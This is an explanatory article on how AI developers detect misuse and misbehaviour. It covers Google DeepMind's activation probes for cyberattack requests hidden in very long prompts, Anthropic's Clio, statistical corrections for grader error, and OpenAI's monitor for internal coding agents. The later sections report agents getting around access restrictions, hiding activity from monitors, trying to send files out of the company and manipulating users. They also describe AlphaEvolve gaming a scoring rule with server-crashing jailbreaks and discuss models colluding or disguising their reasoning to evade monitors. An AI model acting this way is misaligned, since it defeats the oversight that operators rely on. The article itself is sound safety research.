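Anthropic's researchers tested their probe on exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens. Google's Gemini models accept prompts about fifty times as long, enough to hold several complete software projects, and an attacker can put a request for help with a cyberattack anywhere in them. In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that common kinds of probe trained on short prompts missed most attacks in very long ones. They designed probes that catch these attacks, and they had to set thresholds for traffic that differed from the data used to build the probes.

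### How a long prompt hides an attack

A probe scores every token from the model's activations, and some rule must then combine the scores into one verdict. The simplest rule is the mean. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens. Twenty belong to a harmful request and score +5 each, while the other 9,980 are ordinary code and score −1 each. The mean is

(20 × 5 − 9,980 × 1) / 10,000 ≈ −0.99,

which is almost the same as the −1 of a prompt with no attack in it. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the same harmful request would give a mean of +0.2. The maximum is +5 in both cases.

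An attention probe gives each token a learned weight, so that important tokens count for more. If *v*(*j*) is the score of token *j* and *s*(*j*) is its importance, the result is

Σ e^*s*(*j*) *v*(*j*) / Σ e^*s*(*j*).

Suppose each harmful token has an importance 5 higher than that of the other tokens, so that the token counts e⁵, or about 148, times as much. The result for the 10,000-token prompt rises to about +0.4. For a million-token prompt, the result is −0.98, because the unimportant tokens together still outweigh the twenty important ones.

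In Google's tests, the mean probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones. The attention probe missed 10% and 88%. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers built them by adding code from public software projects to short requests, placing each attack at the start of the prompt, at the end, or just before the last project. Real users' long prompts may contain more varied material.

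Training on long prompts largely solved the problem but increased the cost of training 22-fold, mainly because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The researchers therefore looked for better ways to combine the scores. They trained the probes that used these methods on only 3,175 examples, none of them long.

### Maximums and rolling means

The MultiMax probe keeps only the highest score:

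max over *t* of *v*(*t*).

The probe has ten heads, each of which scores the tokens with its own learned weights, and it adds up their ten maximums. The length of the prompt no longer dilutes the attack, but every additional harmless token is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose each short window of text has a one-in-a-million chance of setting one off. For a prompt with 100,000 windows, the chance of at least one false alarm is

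1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%,

compared with 0.01% for a prompt with 100 windows. The calculation assumes that windows err independently. Neighbouring passages of code resemble each other, so the true figure would probably be lower, but it would still rise with length.

The researchers' preferred design, the Max of Rolling Means Attention Probe, makes it harder for one stray token to cause an alarm. For each head, it takes the attention-weighted average over the last ten tokens,

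*m*(*t*) = Σ e^*s*(*j*) *v*(*j*) / Σ e^*s*(*j*), with both sums running from *j* = *t* − 9 to *t*,

and then keeps the highest *m*(*t*) in the prompt. If all ten tokens have equal weight, a single +5 among nine scores of −1 gives an average of −0.4, while ten harmful tokens in a row give +5. The protection is only partial, though. If the stray token has 148 times the weight of its neighbours, the average is about +4.7.

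| How the probe combines scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

MultiMax flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts, so its false alarm rate was about 25 times as high on long ones. With 20 heads instead of ten, it flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The rolling-mean probe does about as well as the attention probe trained on long prompts and takes less compute to train.

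The researchers also tested a simple probe with an exponential moving average, the kind of smoothing that Anthropic uses on live traffic. It caught 98% of long attacks but flagged 14% of ordinary long prompts. This is weak evidence about Anthropic's system, which reads activations from every layer of the model, whereas Google's probes read a single layer halfway through. Google's researchers list the missing comparison as a limitation.

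Google also searched for designs automatically with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the ones that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and rediscovered MultiMax on the way. Its final design did about as well as the rolling-mean probe, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Security work that resembles an attack

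Choosing a threshold is particularly difficult for cyber misuse because much security work is dual-use. A request to check code for weaknesses could come from the code's owner or from an attacker, and the model's activations may be much the same in either case.

Google's test data therefore includes "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks. In one, a user asks how hackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit bureau. Others come from programmers reviewing their own code and from students on training platforms. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast language model instructed to detect misuse, wrongly flagged 14% of the short hard negatives, while the rolling-mean probe flagged 7%.

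### Which errors count most

The researchers chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates on nine datasets. Their published results match the formula

(50*F* + 5*M* + 2*H*) / 57,

where *F* is the average false positive rate on the two sets of ordinary traffic, *M* is the average share of attacks missed on five sets, and *H* is the average false positive rate on the two sets of hard negatives. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, *F* is 0.5%, *M* is 11.5% and *H* is 16.9%, which gives an overall error of 2.04%. This is a score for comparing systems, and it doesn't mean that Flash gets 98% of requests right.

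Ordinary traffic has the largest weight because nearly all requests are harmless. The researchers accept occasional false alarms on security questions, so students and defenders would trigger them more often than other users.

The weights also imply a judgment about how bad each error is. For the service with 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, one percentage point of *F* means about 100,000 more false alarms a day, while one point of *M* means one more missed attack. Since the formula gives *F* ten times the weight of *M*, it treats one missed attack as equal to 10,000 false alarms. If a different share of requests were harmful, the same weights would imply a different ratio.

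An earlier version of the formula gave missed attacks a weight of 1. The researchers raised the weight to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks. The table shows the rolling-mean probe's results under both versions, although the researchers may have selected a different training run for each.

| Weight on missed attacks | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
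|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

With 10 million short requests a day, the change would raise false alarms from about 21,000 to 70,000 and catch about eight more of the 100 attacks. At the higher weight, precision would be only about 0.13%. A probe with this threshold could reasonably trigger a second check but would be a poor choice for blocking users without one.

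If the data used to choose a threshold closely resembles the test data, the threshold will look better in testing than it will be once users start asking for other things. Google therefore made the datasets differ. The harmless short prompts for training came from one Google product, and those for validation (choosing the threshold) and testing came from another. None of the validation prompts were about coding, while all of the test prompts were. A threshold that still works after such a change is more likely to keep working when live traffic changes.

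### Sending only the uncertain middle to a language model

Google's cascade has two thresholds, *t*₀ and *t*₁. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below *t*₀ and as an attack if the score is above *t*₁. Only prompts with scores between the two go to a language model, which decides. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, every suspicious exchange goes to the second stage, even those with the highest probe scores.

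To find good thresholds, the researchers start with a system that sends every prompt to the language model. They then let the probe classify the prompts with the highest and lowest probe scores, starting where this adds the least error per language model call avoided. At first the error falls, because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that the language model gets wrong.

| System | Overall error | Language model calls |
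|---|---|---|
| Rolling-mean probe | 2.64% | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | Every prompt |
| Both in a cascade | Below 2.04% | About 3% to 8% of prompts |

As in Anthropic's system, the cost depends almost entirely on the share of prompts that reach the second stage. The researchers report this share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, so the cascade would cost roughly 3% to 8% as much as running Flash on every prompt, if the prompts that reach Flash are of average length. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger and more expensive model, performed worse than Flash as the second stage at every level of cost.

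These differences in error are uncertain. The researchers call their 95% confidence intervals relatively wide, and the intervals for most of the settings they compared overlap. Applying their method to the published results gives Flash an interval of about 1.7% to 2.4%. Much of that width comes from the 812 ordinary long prompts, where one more false alarm raises the overall error by 0.05 percentage points. The probe flagged ten of these prompts and Flash flagged six.

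The main source of uncertainty in the probes' results is the random starting point of training. The researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest validation error. The typical rolling-mean probe had an overall error of about 2.7% on the test data. The best had 2.2%, but nobody could have identified that probe in advance. Most of this uncertainty carries over to the cascade. The cascade's results also look slightly better than they should because the researchers compared thresholds on the test data. They consider this harmless because they were adjusting only one setting.

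A developer with a fixed budget could switch randomly between two pairs of thresholds to get a cost between those of the two pairs. The researchers advise against this for security reasons, because an attacker could repeat a request until it happened to get through. The setting with the lowest error doesn't require random switching.

### Attackers who rewrite their requests

The new designs helped much less against people who disguise their requests. The researchers simulated this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as stories, and counted a rewrite as successful only if the monitor missed it and Gemini's answer was still harmful. The rolling-mean probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks in the test set, compared with 43% for the older attention probe and 21% for Flash. The rolling-mean probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages, possibly because its training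 data contained only 41 examples of these.

In one experiment, an attacking model had ten turns to fool the monitor and was told after each whether it had succeeded. It did no better than a model that repeated its first attempt ten times. After AlphaEvolve improved the attacker's instructions, a single attempt succeeded 26% of the time. If every request had that chance on every try, at least one of ten tries would succeed 95% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because some requests are much harder to disguise than others.

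AlphaEvolve also exploited a flaw in this task's scoring rule, which counted a missing answer as a success. It wrote jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers. The researchers changed the rule to count a missing answer as a failure.

The study covers only what users send to the model. Google's researchers did not test whether their probes could also stop an answer partway, as Anthropic's probe can. A request that looks like ordinary programming would pass an input check even if Gemini answered it with a working attack tool.

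### Probes in the live product, and later results

Google says the research informed its deployment of probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini. But the error rates above come from test sets, so they don't measure how many live requests the deployed probes flag or how many attacks they miss.

Google had reasons to add such safeguards before its models became extremely capable. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model solved 11 of 12 difficult hacking exercises, which passed Google's early warning level for cyberattacks. It solved none of 13 harder exercises from start to finish, and Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level. Google kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution, though the report's cybersecurity section refers to them only as "mitigations". Google DeepMind (2025), describing the framework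 behind these levels, says that applying safeguards before a model reaches a critical level is part of its standard approach.

Later research has found a weakness in probes that depend on the highest scores. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, whose team includes Anthropic researchers, argue that a few technical words can trigger such probes in harmless expert conversations. Their probe uses the same 16-token averages as Anthropic's, but takes the mean of the eight highest:

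*z* = (*z̄*₁ + *z̄*₂ + … + *z̄*₈) / 8.

Training also penalises uneven scores within harmless conversations. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, the probes' recall on weapons-related conversations was 35.55% higher than that of strong earlier probes of this type.

This design probably would not solve the problem with very long prompts. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so all eight highest-scoring windows can come from a single passage of 23 tokens, and a longer prompt contains more such passages. The conversations that He and colleagues used to test weapons-related misuse averaged about 3,000 tokens, which is too short to settle the question.

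Small changes to the text or the hardware can also affect a probe. *Latent Undertow* (2026), which bases its tests on Google's classification of probe designs, found that a typo changes activations sharply at the altered token and much less in the text that follows. A typo in a long prompt might therefore change the maximum of a probe's scores, but would hardly change their mean. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examined rounding differences that arise when a server processes requests in larger batches or with lower numerical precision. When a probe read only the prompt, as Google's do, these differences changed fewer than one verdict in a thousand, which could still be thousands a day on the example service. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the overall accuracy, so the study recommends comparing verdicts prompt by prompt.

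## Measuring rare harms from samples of live traffic: Clio and later studies

A classifier detects only the kinds of harm its developer trained it to recognise, so it can't find misuse that nobody anticipated. Its flag rate also doesn't show how common a harm is, because it flags some harmless conversations and misses some harmful ones. Developers therefore also study samples of live traffic after the conversations have ended. Unlike OpenAI's replays for unreleased models, these studies examine the original conversations.

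### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic built Clio to find patterns of use that nobody had thought to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how the system sorts a million conversations into topics without employees having to read them.

First, a small language model, Claude 3 Haiku, summarises the user's request in at most two sentences. It is instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details. The thriller writer's conversation might become "the user asked for help with a poisoning scene and for the dose of a poison". The model can also record other attributes, such as the conversation's language or a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is.

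An embedding model then turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm uses these numbers to sort the summaries into *k* clusters. It assigns each summary to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. Anthropic keeps *k* secret because the number could help spammers work out how much traffic they can send without forming a cluster of their own.

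A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones outside it, which helps it choose a name that sets the cluster apart. Clio then drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Finally, a model audits the remaining clusters and removes any whose description contains private details.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. It placed 84% correctly in a similar set on 18 harmful topics. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also made the test conversations worse. They checked Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations by hand and found 96% accurate. The main fault was that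 summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests, though usually not the most harmful ones.

The Clio researchers estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 for the summaries. At that price, a service with 10 million daily conversations could process all of them for about $4,900 a day. The estimate assumes 2024 prices and an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation, so analyzing long agent sessions would cost far more.

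### What the classifiers had missed

Anthropic used Clio to check its safety classifiers on 500,000 conversations from autumn 2024. For each cluster of conversations, the researchers compared the average concern score with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, and the researchers looked for errors in the clusters where the two measures disagreed.

The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and 60% in a cluster of requests for an extremely sexual and violent novel. They also raised false alarms about job applications, harmless programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. These are errors only if the concern scores are correct, and those scores also come from a language model.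 In the check of 200 conversations, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings, so a disagreement is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the classifier was wrong. Claude may also have refused the requests in conversations that the classifiers didn't flag.

Some abuse can't be detected from any single conversation. Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to produce spam, and removed them. Another cluster contained sexual role-play from many accounts that all used the same complicated prompt. Anthropic says it takes no automatic action against accounts based on clusters alone.

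Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is unsuitable for finding a single case of extreme misuse. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, a sample of a million contains about ten harmful requests. K-means would probably put those ten in larger clusters about chemistry or crime fiction, and the cluster names wouldn't mention them.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

To estimate how common a known kind of harm is, a developer can write instructions for a grader and count the conversations it flags. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives such estimates for users who may be in distress.

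| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two percentages into about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. The categories overlap, so adding the numbers would count some people twice. For suicidal intent, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

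OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It gives neither a sample size nor the grader's error rates, which makes the estimates hard to judge. Counting users instead of messages can also raise the error rate. Suppose a grader reads messages one at a time and wrongly flags 1 harmless message in 100,000. If every user sent 50 messages a week, false alarms alone would put 0.05% of users in the weekly count, a third of the 0.15% that OpenAI reports for suicidal planning.

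### Conversations that could mislead the user

Anthropic published more of its method in a study of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured how often a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, moral judgments that aren't their own, or actions that don't fit their values. They call this disempowerment. In one group of conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In another, it wrote romantic messages for users, who apparently sent them unchanged.

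In the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. Because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next, the ratings mostly measure the potential for harm.

Opus found severe potential for false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. In 0.048%, users showed signs of having adopted such beliefs (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%). In 0.018%, they showed signs of having acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These last two rates are probably too low, since most people who regret a message don't return to tell Claude.

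The overall rates depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up roughly 40% of the traffic. A chatbot with fewer programmers among its users could have a much higher overall rate even if it behaved the same way.

The confidence intervals are narrow because the sample is large, but they cover only sampling error. In validation tests, the screening step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. If it lost severe cases at the same rate, the 0.076% should be about 0.085%. Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. The false-belief clusters contain 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe, of which roughly 6,000 were rated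 moderate. If Opus had wrongly rated another 300 moderate conversations as severe, they would make up more than a quarter of the 1,140 severe cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as high-precision estimates.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If a developer knows the grader's recall *R* and false positive rate *F*, it can correct the measured rate. When the true rate is *p*, the grader's correct and false marks together give a measured rate of

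*m* = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*.

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*m* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that act as graders. Suppose a grader marks 0.15% of users, the share that OpenAI reports for suicidal planning. The table shows what the true rate would be under different hypothetical error rates.

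| False positive rate | Recall | Corrected rate | People among 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0.19% | 1.5 million |
| 0.05% | 80% | 0.125% | 1 million |
| 0.05% | 40% | 0.25% | 2 million |
| 0.15% | 80% | 0% | None |

A false positive rate of 0.15% would normally be excellent, but here it would account for every marked user. With a rate of 0.2%, the formula gives a negative number of people, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) calls meaningless as a prevalence. A negative result usually means the grader produces fewer false positives on live traffic than it did in validation, or one of the samples was too small.

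The developer therefore has to know the false positive rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, and measuring it that precisely takes many human labels. Suppose reviewers confirm that 10,000 conversations are harmless, and the grader wrongly marks five of them as harmful. The estimated false positive rate is 0.05%, with a 95% interval from about 0.016% to 0.117%. The corrected rate could be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.17%, even if the measured rate and the recall are exactly right.

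Errors in estimating recall matter most when recall is low. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator, *R* − *F*, is small. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders for agents that handle transactions, reports a grader with recall of about 20% that marked nothing on one set of conversations. Without independent human labels, a developer can't tell whether those conversations had no defects or had a kind of defect the grader doesn't recognise.

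Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has measured the share of views that go to forbidden posts every day for over a year. Chatbot monitoring doesn't measure views, but the statistics are the same. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that Pinterest writes its grader's instructions mainly to minimise false positives, provided that recall stays high enough. Pinterest applies the correction when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the table's second row, the false positive rate is a third of the measured rate.

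False positives inflate a low measured rate, so before Pinterest accepts a sudden rise as real, it grades the same items again and has experts check the ones that most influence the estimate. It estimates the grader's error rates on items drawn the same way as the main sample, because a grader may make more mistakes on risky posts than on a convenient test set.

### Uniform and score-based samples

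A uniform sample, in which every conversation has the same chance of selection, gives an unbiased estimate of how common a harm is, but measuring rare harms takes very large samples. A sample of 1.5 million conversations would contain only about 15 cases of a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, and the count could easily be 8 or 23 by chance. A grader with a false positive rate of 0.01% would add about 150 false cases.

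Developers can find more harmful cases by sampling mostly from requests that a classifier scored highly. Suppose a service has 1 million requests and reviewers have time to read 2,000. They take 1,000 at random from the 10,000 highest-scoring requests and find 50 harmful ones. This 5% rate implies about 500 harmful requests among those 10,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 370 to 650.

They take the other 1,000 from the remaining 990,000 unflagged requests and find no harmful ones. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of these requests could still be harmful, which is almost 3,000. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the unflagged requests, which could include six times as many harmful ones as the group in which the reviewers found 50.

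A uniform sample of 2,000 would probably contain only one of the 500 harmful requests. If reviewers found one, the whole million could plausibly contain anywhere from about a dozen to 2,800. Sampling by score gives a much higher minimum but doesn't lower the maximum. To lower the maximum, reviewers would need to read more of the low-scored requests. If they read 200 high-scored requests and 1,800 low-scored ones, they would expect to find 10 harmful requests in the high-scored group. If they found none in the low-scored group, the upper limit for that group would fall to 1,650.

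The estimate also has to weight each sampled request by the inverse of its chance of selection. In the original split, each sampled request from the high-scored group represents 10 requests, while each one from the rest represents 990. If a reviewer mistakenly marks one harmless request in the second sample as harmful, the estimated total almost triples, from 500 to 1,490.

Pinterest uses a continuous version of this method. It gives each post a weight

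*w* = *C*(*s* + ε),

where *C* is the number of views that day, *s* is a classifier's risk score and ε is a small positive constant. A post's chance of selection is proportional to *w*, and the estimate divides each selected post's views by that chance. The constant ensures that even a post with a score near zero can enter the sample. Without it, the classifier's blind spots would also be blind spots in the measurement. Posts that have no score yet get a typical one, such as the day's median.

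In production, this method found 6 to 11 times as many forbidden posts as sampling by views alone, with the same number of labels. But relying too much on the scores makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using *s* made the confidence interval about 46% narrower than ignoring the scores. Using *s*⁴ made it 2.9 times as wide as using *s*, because a few low-scored posts had a very large influence whenever they entered the sample. When the researchers made the classifier worse, the interval widened by up to 63%, but the average estimate hardly changed.

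With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each kind of content, Pinterest can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence from one week to the next. It pages the person responsible when a change is larger than that. However, Dobi and colleagues say that shifts in topics and ambiguous rules often cause more of the daily variation than sampling does, and extra labels don't reduce the variation from those sources.

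### Privacy, and traffic that no sample includes

In all these studies, a language model reads private conversations, and users may object to that even if no employee sees the text. Anthropic replies that analysts see only descriptions of large groups. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The result for cluster descriptions is weak evidence because the sample was probably small. At 100 conversations per cluster, the size that Anthropic's cost estimate assumes, there would be only about 50 descriptions, so the true rate could be as high as 6%.

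Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio offers no formal privacy guarantee, such as a mathematical limit on how much its results could reveal about a single user. It relies on several imperfect layers of protection, which could all fail on the same conversation. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how an attacker might extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

The reply also doesn't cover Anthropic's own safety investigations, where Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum cluster size or the privacy audit. Authorised staff can link these results to individual accounts, since Anthropic could hardly remove a network of spammers without identifying their accounts. Users' privacy then depends on rules about who may see the results and when staff may open a conversation.

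Protecting privacy also leaves gaps in the data. Clio's published results exclude business customers and everyone who uses Claude through the API. The safety investigations include some API traffic, but not trusted organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain their data. Researchers can't measure harm in the excluded traffic, however large their sample. Sharma and colleagues also analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether a user who asked for advice later came back having followed it.

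Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations long enough to show whether disempowerment had become more common, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which it keeps for longer. In these, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

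The rise may partly reflect a change in who rates conversations, and why. As models improve, fewer people have reason to complain about broken code, so personal conversations could make up more of the rated sample without becoming more common in overall traffic. Users also rated conversations with potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. To measure the trend in ordinary traffic, Anthropic would have had to know what to look for in those conversations and grade them before deleting them.

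## Reviewing agent sessions after they end: OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

A coding agent's log contains better evidence of harm than a chat transcript, because it records the commands the agent ran and their results. A reviewer can see whether the agent deleted a database or only suggested deleting it. OpenAI uses these logs to monitor the coding agents its employees use, and has a large model read nearly every session instead of a sample.

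OpenAI described this system in March 2026. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), internal agents are a particularly sensitive case because they can use some of the company's systems, read the code behind its safeguards and, in some cases, try to change that code.

### From a finished session to an alert

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI asks an agent to speed up a slow program. The agent needs a file it isn't allowed to open, gets around the restriction and finishes the job. When the session ends, the monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives the whole record. This includes all messages and standing instructions, the agent's tool calls and their output, and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts).

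The monitor looks for behaviour that conflicts with the engineer's intentions or the company's security and compliance rules. It assigns each case a category and a severity level, and alerts staff to serious ones. Members of the safety oversight and security incident teams then investigate. They see only the sessions the monitor has flagged, which limits how much of their colleagues' work they read.

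The monitor finishes its review within 30 minutes of the end of a session. If an agent leaks a password in the first minute of a six-hour session, the alert could arrive almost six and a half hours later.

OpenAI found agents getting around restrictions, hiding activity from monitors, and trying to send files outside the company and to manipulate users. It found no real case of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). In one session, an agent was denied access, tried several ways around the restriction and finally switched to a permitted method. OpenAI concluded that its instructions had encouraged the workaround attempts. Rewording the instructions made such incidents less frequent but did not end them.

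Severity can be hard to judge because it depends partly on what the agent was trying to do. In another session, an automated process asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began replying with requests to delete files and ignore earlier instructions. OpenAI thought this looked like extreme confusion. Some readers of its account thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop, which would make the replies a deliberate attempt at manipulation.

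### About seven alerts a day

Over five months, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by its staff. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

A thousand alerts in 150 days is about seven a day. If there were 30 million sessions, the monitor reviewed 200,000 a day and sent about one in 30,000 to people. The rate would be one in 20,000 with 20 million sessions and one in 90,000 with 90 million.

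If each alert took an hour to review, seven alerts would take one reviewer most of a working day. But agents also run at night and at weekends, and keeping one person on duty at all hours takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks. Most of the staffing cost would therefore come from keeping someone available rather than from reviewing alerts.

The low number of alerts also limits the false positive rate. Even if all 1,000 were false alarms, the monitor would have wrongly escalated about 0.003% of 30 million sessions. Anthropic's classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries, about 15 times that rate. The low alert count could mean that OpenAI's monitor is very accurate, or that it needs such strong evidence for a moderate alert that it misses many real cases.

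OpenAI's monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Most of the rest came from local or unusual setups. If those setups accounted for 30,000 of 30 million sessions and their sessions behaved like the monitored ones, they would have produced about one moderate alert, so the missing coverage matters only if they were much riskier. The 99.9% doesn't include research workloads, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored all training and other model runs with tools.

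### No alerts at the highest severity

By the rule of three, no severe alerts in 30 million sessions would put the rate of such alerts below one in 10 million. The rate of severe misbehaviour could be much higher, depending on the monitor's recall. If the monitor catches each severe case with probability *R*, the chance that it misses all of *n* cases is

(1 − *R*)ⁿ.

The table shows how many severe cases could have occurred while still leaving at least a 5% chance of no alert.

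| Recall for severe cases | Largest number of cases |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

The formula assumes that each case has an independent chance of being detected. But a model that had learned to conceal its aims might escape detection in every session, in which case repeated attempts would not make an alert more likely. This is a serious problem for the estimate because the highest level is meant for scheming.

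OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour the monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor performed perfectly in a separate test in which an agent tries to sabotage changes to code, but OpenAI notes that this test is easier than real use in several respects.

The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported through other channels. If there were 20 such cases and employees noticed misbehaviour at random, catching all 20 would imply a recall of at least 86% with 95% confidence. But employees are more likely to notice a missing folder than a subtle flaw in a thousand lines of code, and the monitor probably is too. One reader of OpenAI's account objected that employee reports were therefore a low bar, and asked how the monitor did against attacks meant to evade it.

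An OpenAI researcher who worked on the monitor replied that a model would have to devise such an attack itself. The researcher said the monitor should detect this planning because current models seemed unable to control their chains of thought, and added that deliberately attacking the monitor, including by training models to disguise their reasoning, had become a high priority. The reply is reasonable for the models of March 2026, but it depends entirely on the chain of thought remaining informative.

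### Using a model to monitor its own family

Another reader objected that if GPT-5.4 ever began to scheme, it might not report other copies of itself. The researcher agreed that OpenAI needed to watch for collusion, but argued that the most capable models were still the best choice for now. OpenAI also has every session read by several monitors, including older models. Most of the misbehaviour it had found came from an excessive drive to complete the task.

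Some evidence favors using more capable models as monitors. When OpenAI tested models on the related task of approving agents' actions, the more capable ones were better at detecting risk and understanding what users wanted. Adding older models should also help, but less than adding equally good models from another company, because models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes.

The claim about an excessive drive to complete tasks is weaker support because it rests mostly on the monitors' reports. OpenAI would see the same pattern if the monitors failed to flag scheming by related models. Human review of a random sample of unflagged sessions would provide more independent evidence, although people might also miss subtle cases.

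### Checking an action before it runs

OpenAI hopes that faster monitoring will eventually allow it to check actions before they run. The system would have to hold each action until the check finished, and the monitor would have to judge the action without seeing the rest of the session. In a session with 200 tool calls, checks that took 5 seconds each would add nearly 17 minutes. If the monitor wrongly stopped 0.1% of harmless actions, it would interrupt about 18% of harmless sessions of that length.

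Checking only the risky actions reduces both problems. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. A separate approval policy sets when Codex must ask before acting, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains. In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, a mode in which a second agent answers these requests instead of the user.

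Constant requests for approval had become a security problem. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users turned off the sandbox's restrictions or approved commands they didn't understand. A sizable minority of internal users had automatically allowed every command beginning with "python", a rule broad enough to cover almost any program.

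Auto-review begins when the agent requests an action the sandbox doesn't allow, such as opening a network connection. The reviewer, GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, receives a shortened transcript and the exact request. It considers what the user wanted and how much damage the action could do, then approves or denies the request. After a denial, the agent receives the reason and must find a safer approach or ask the user.

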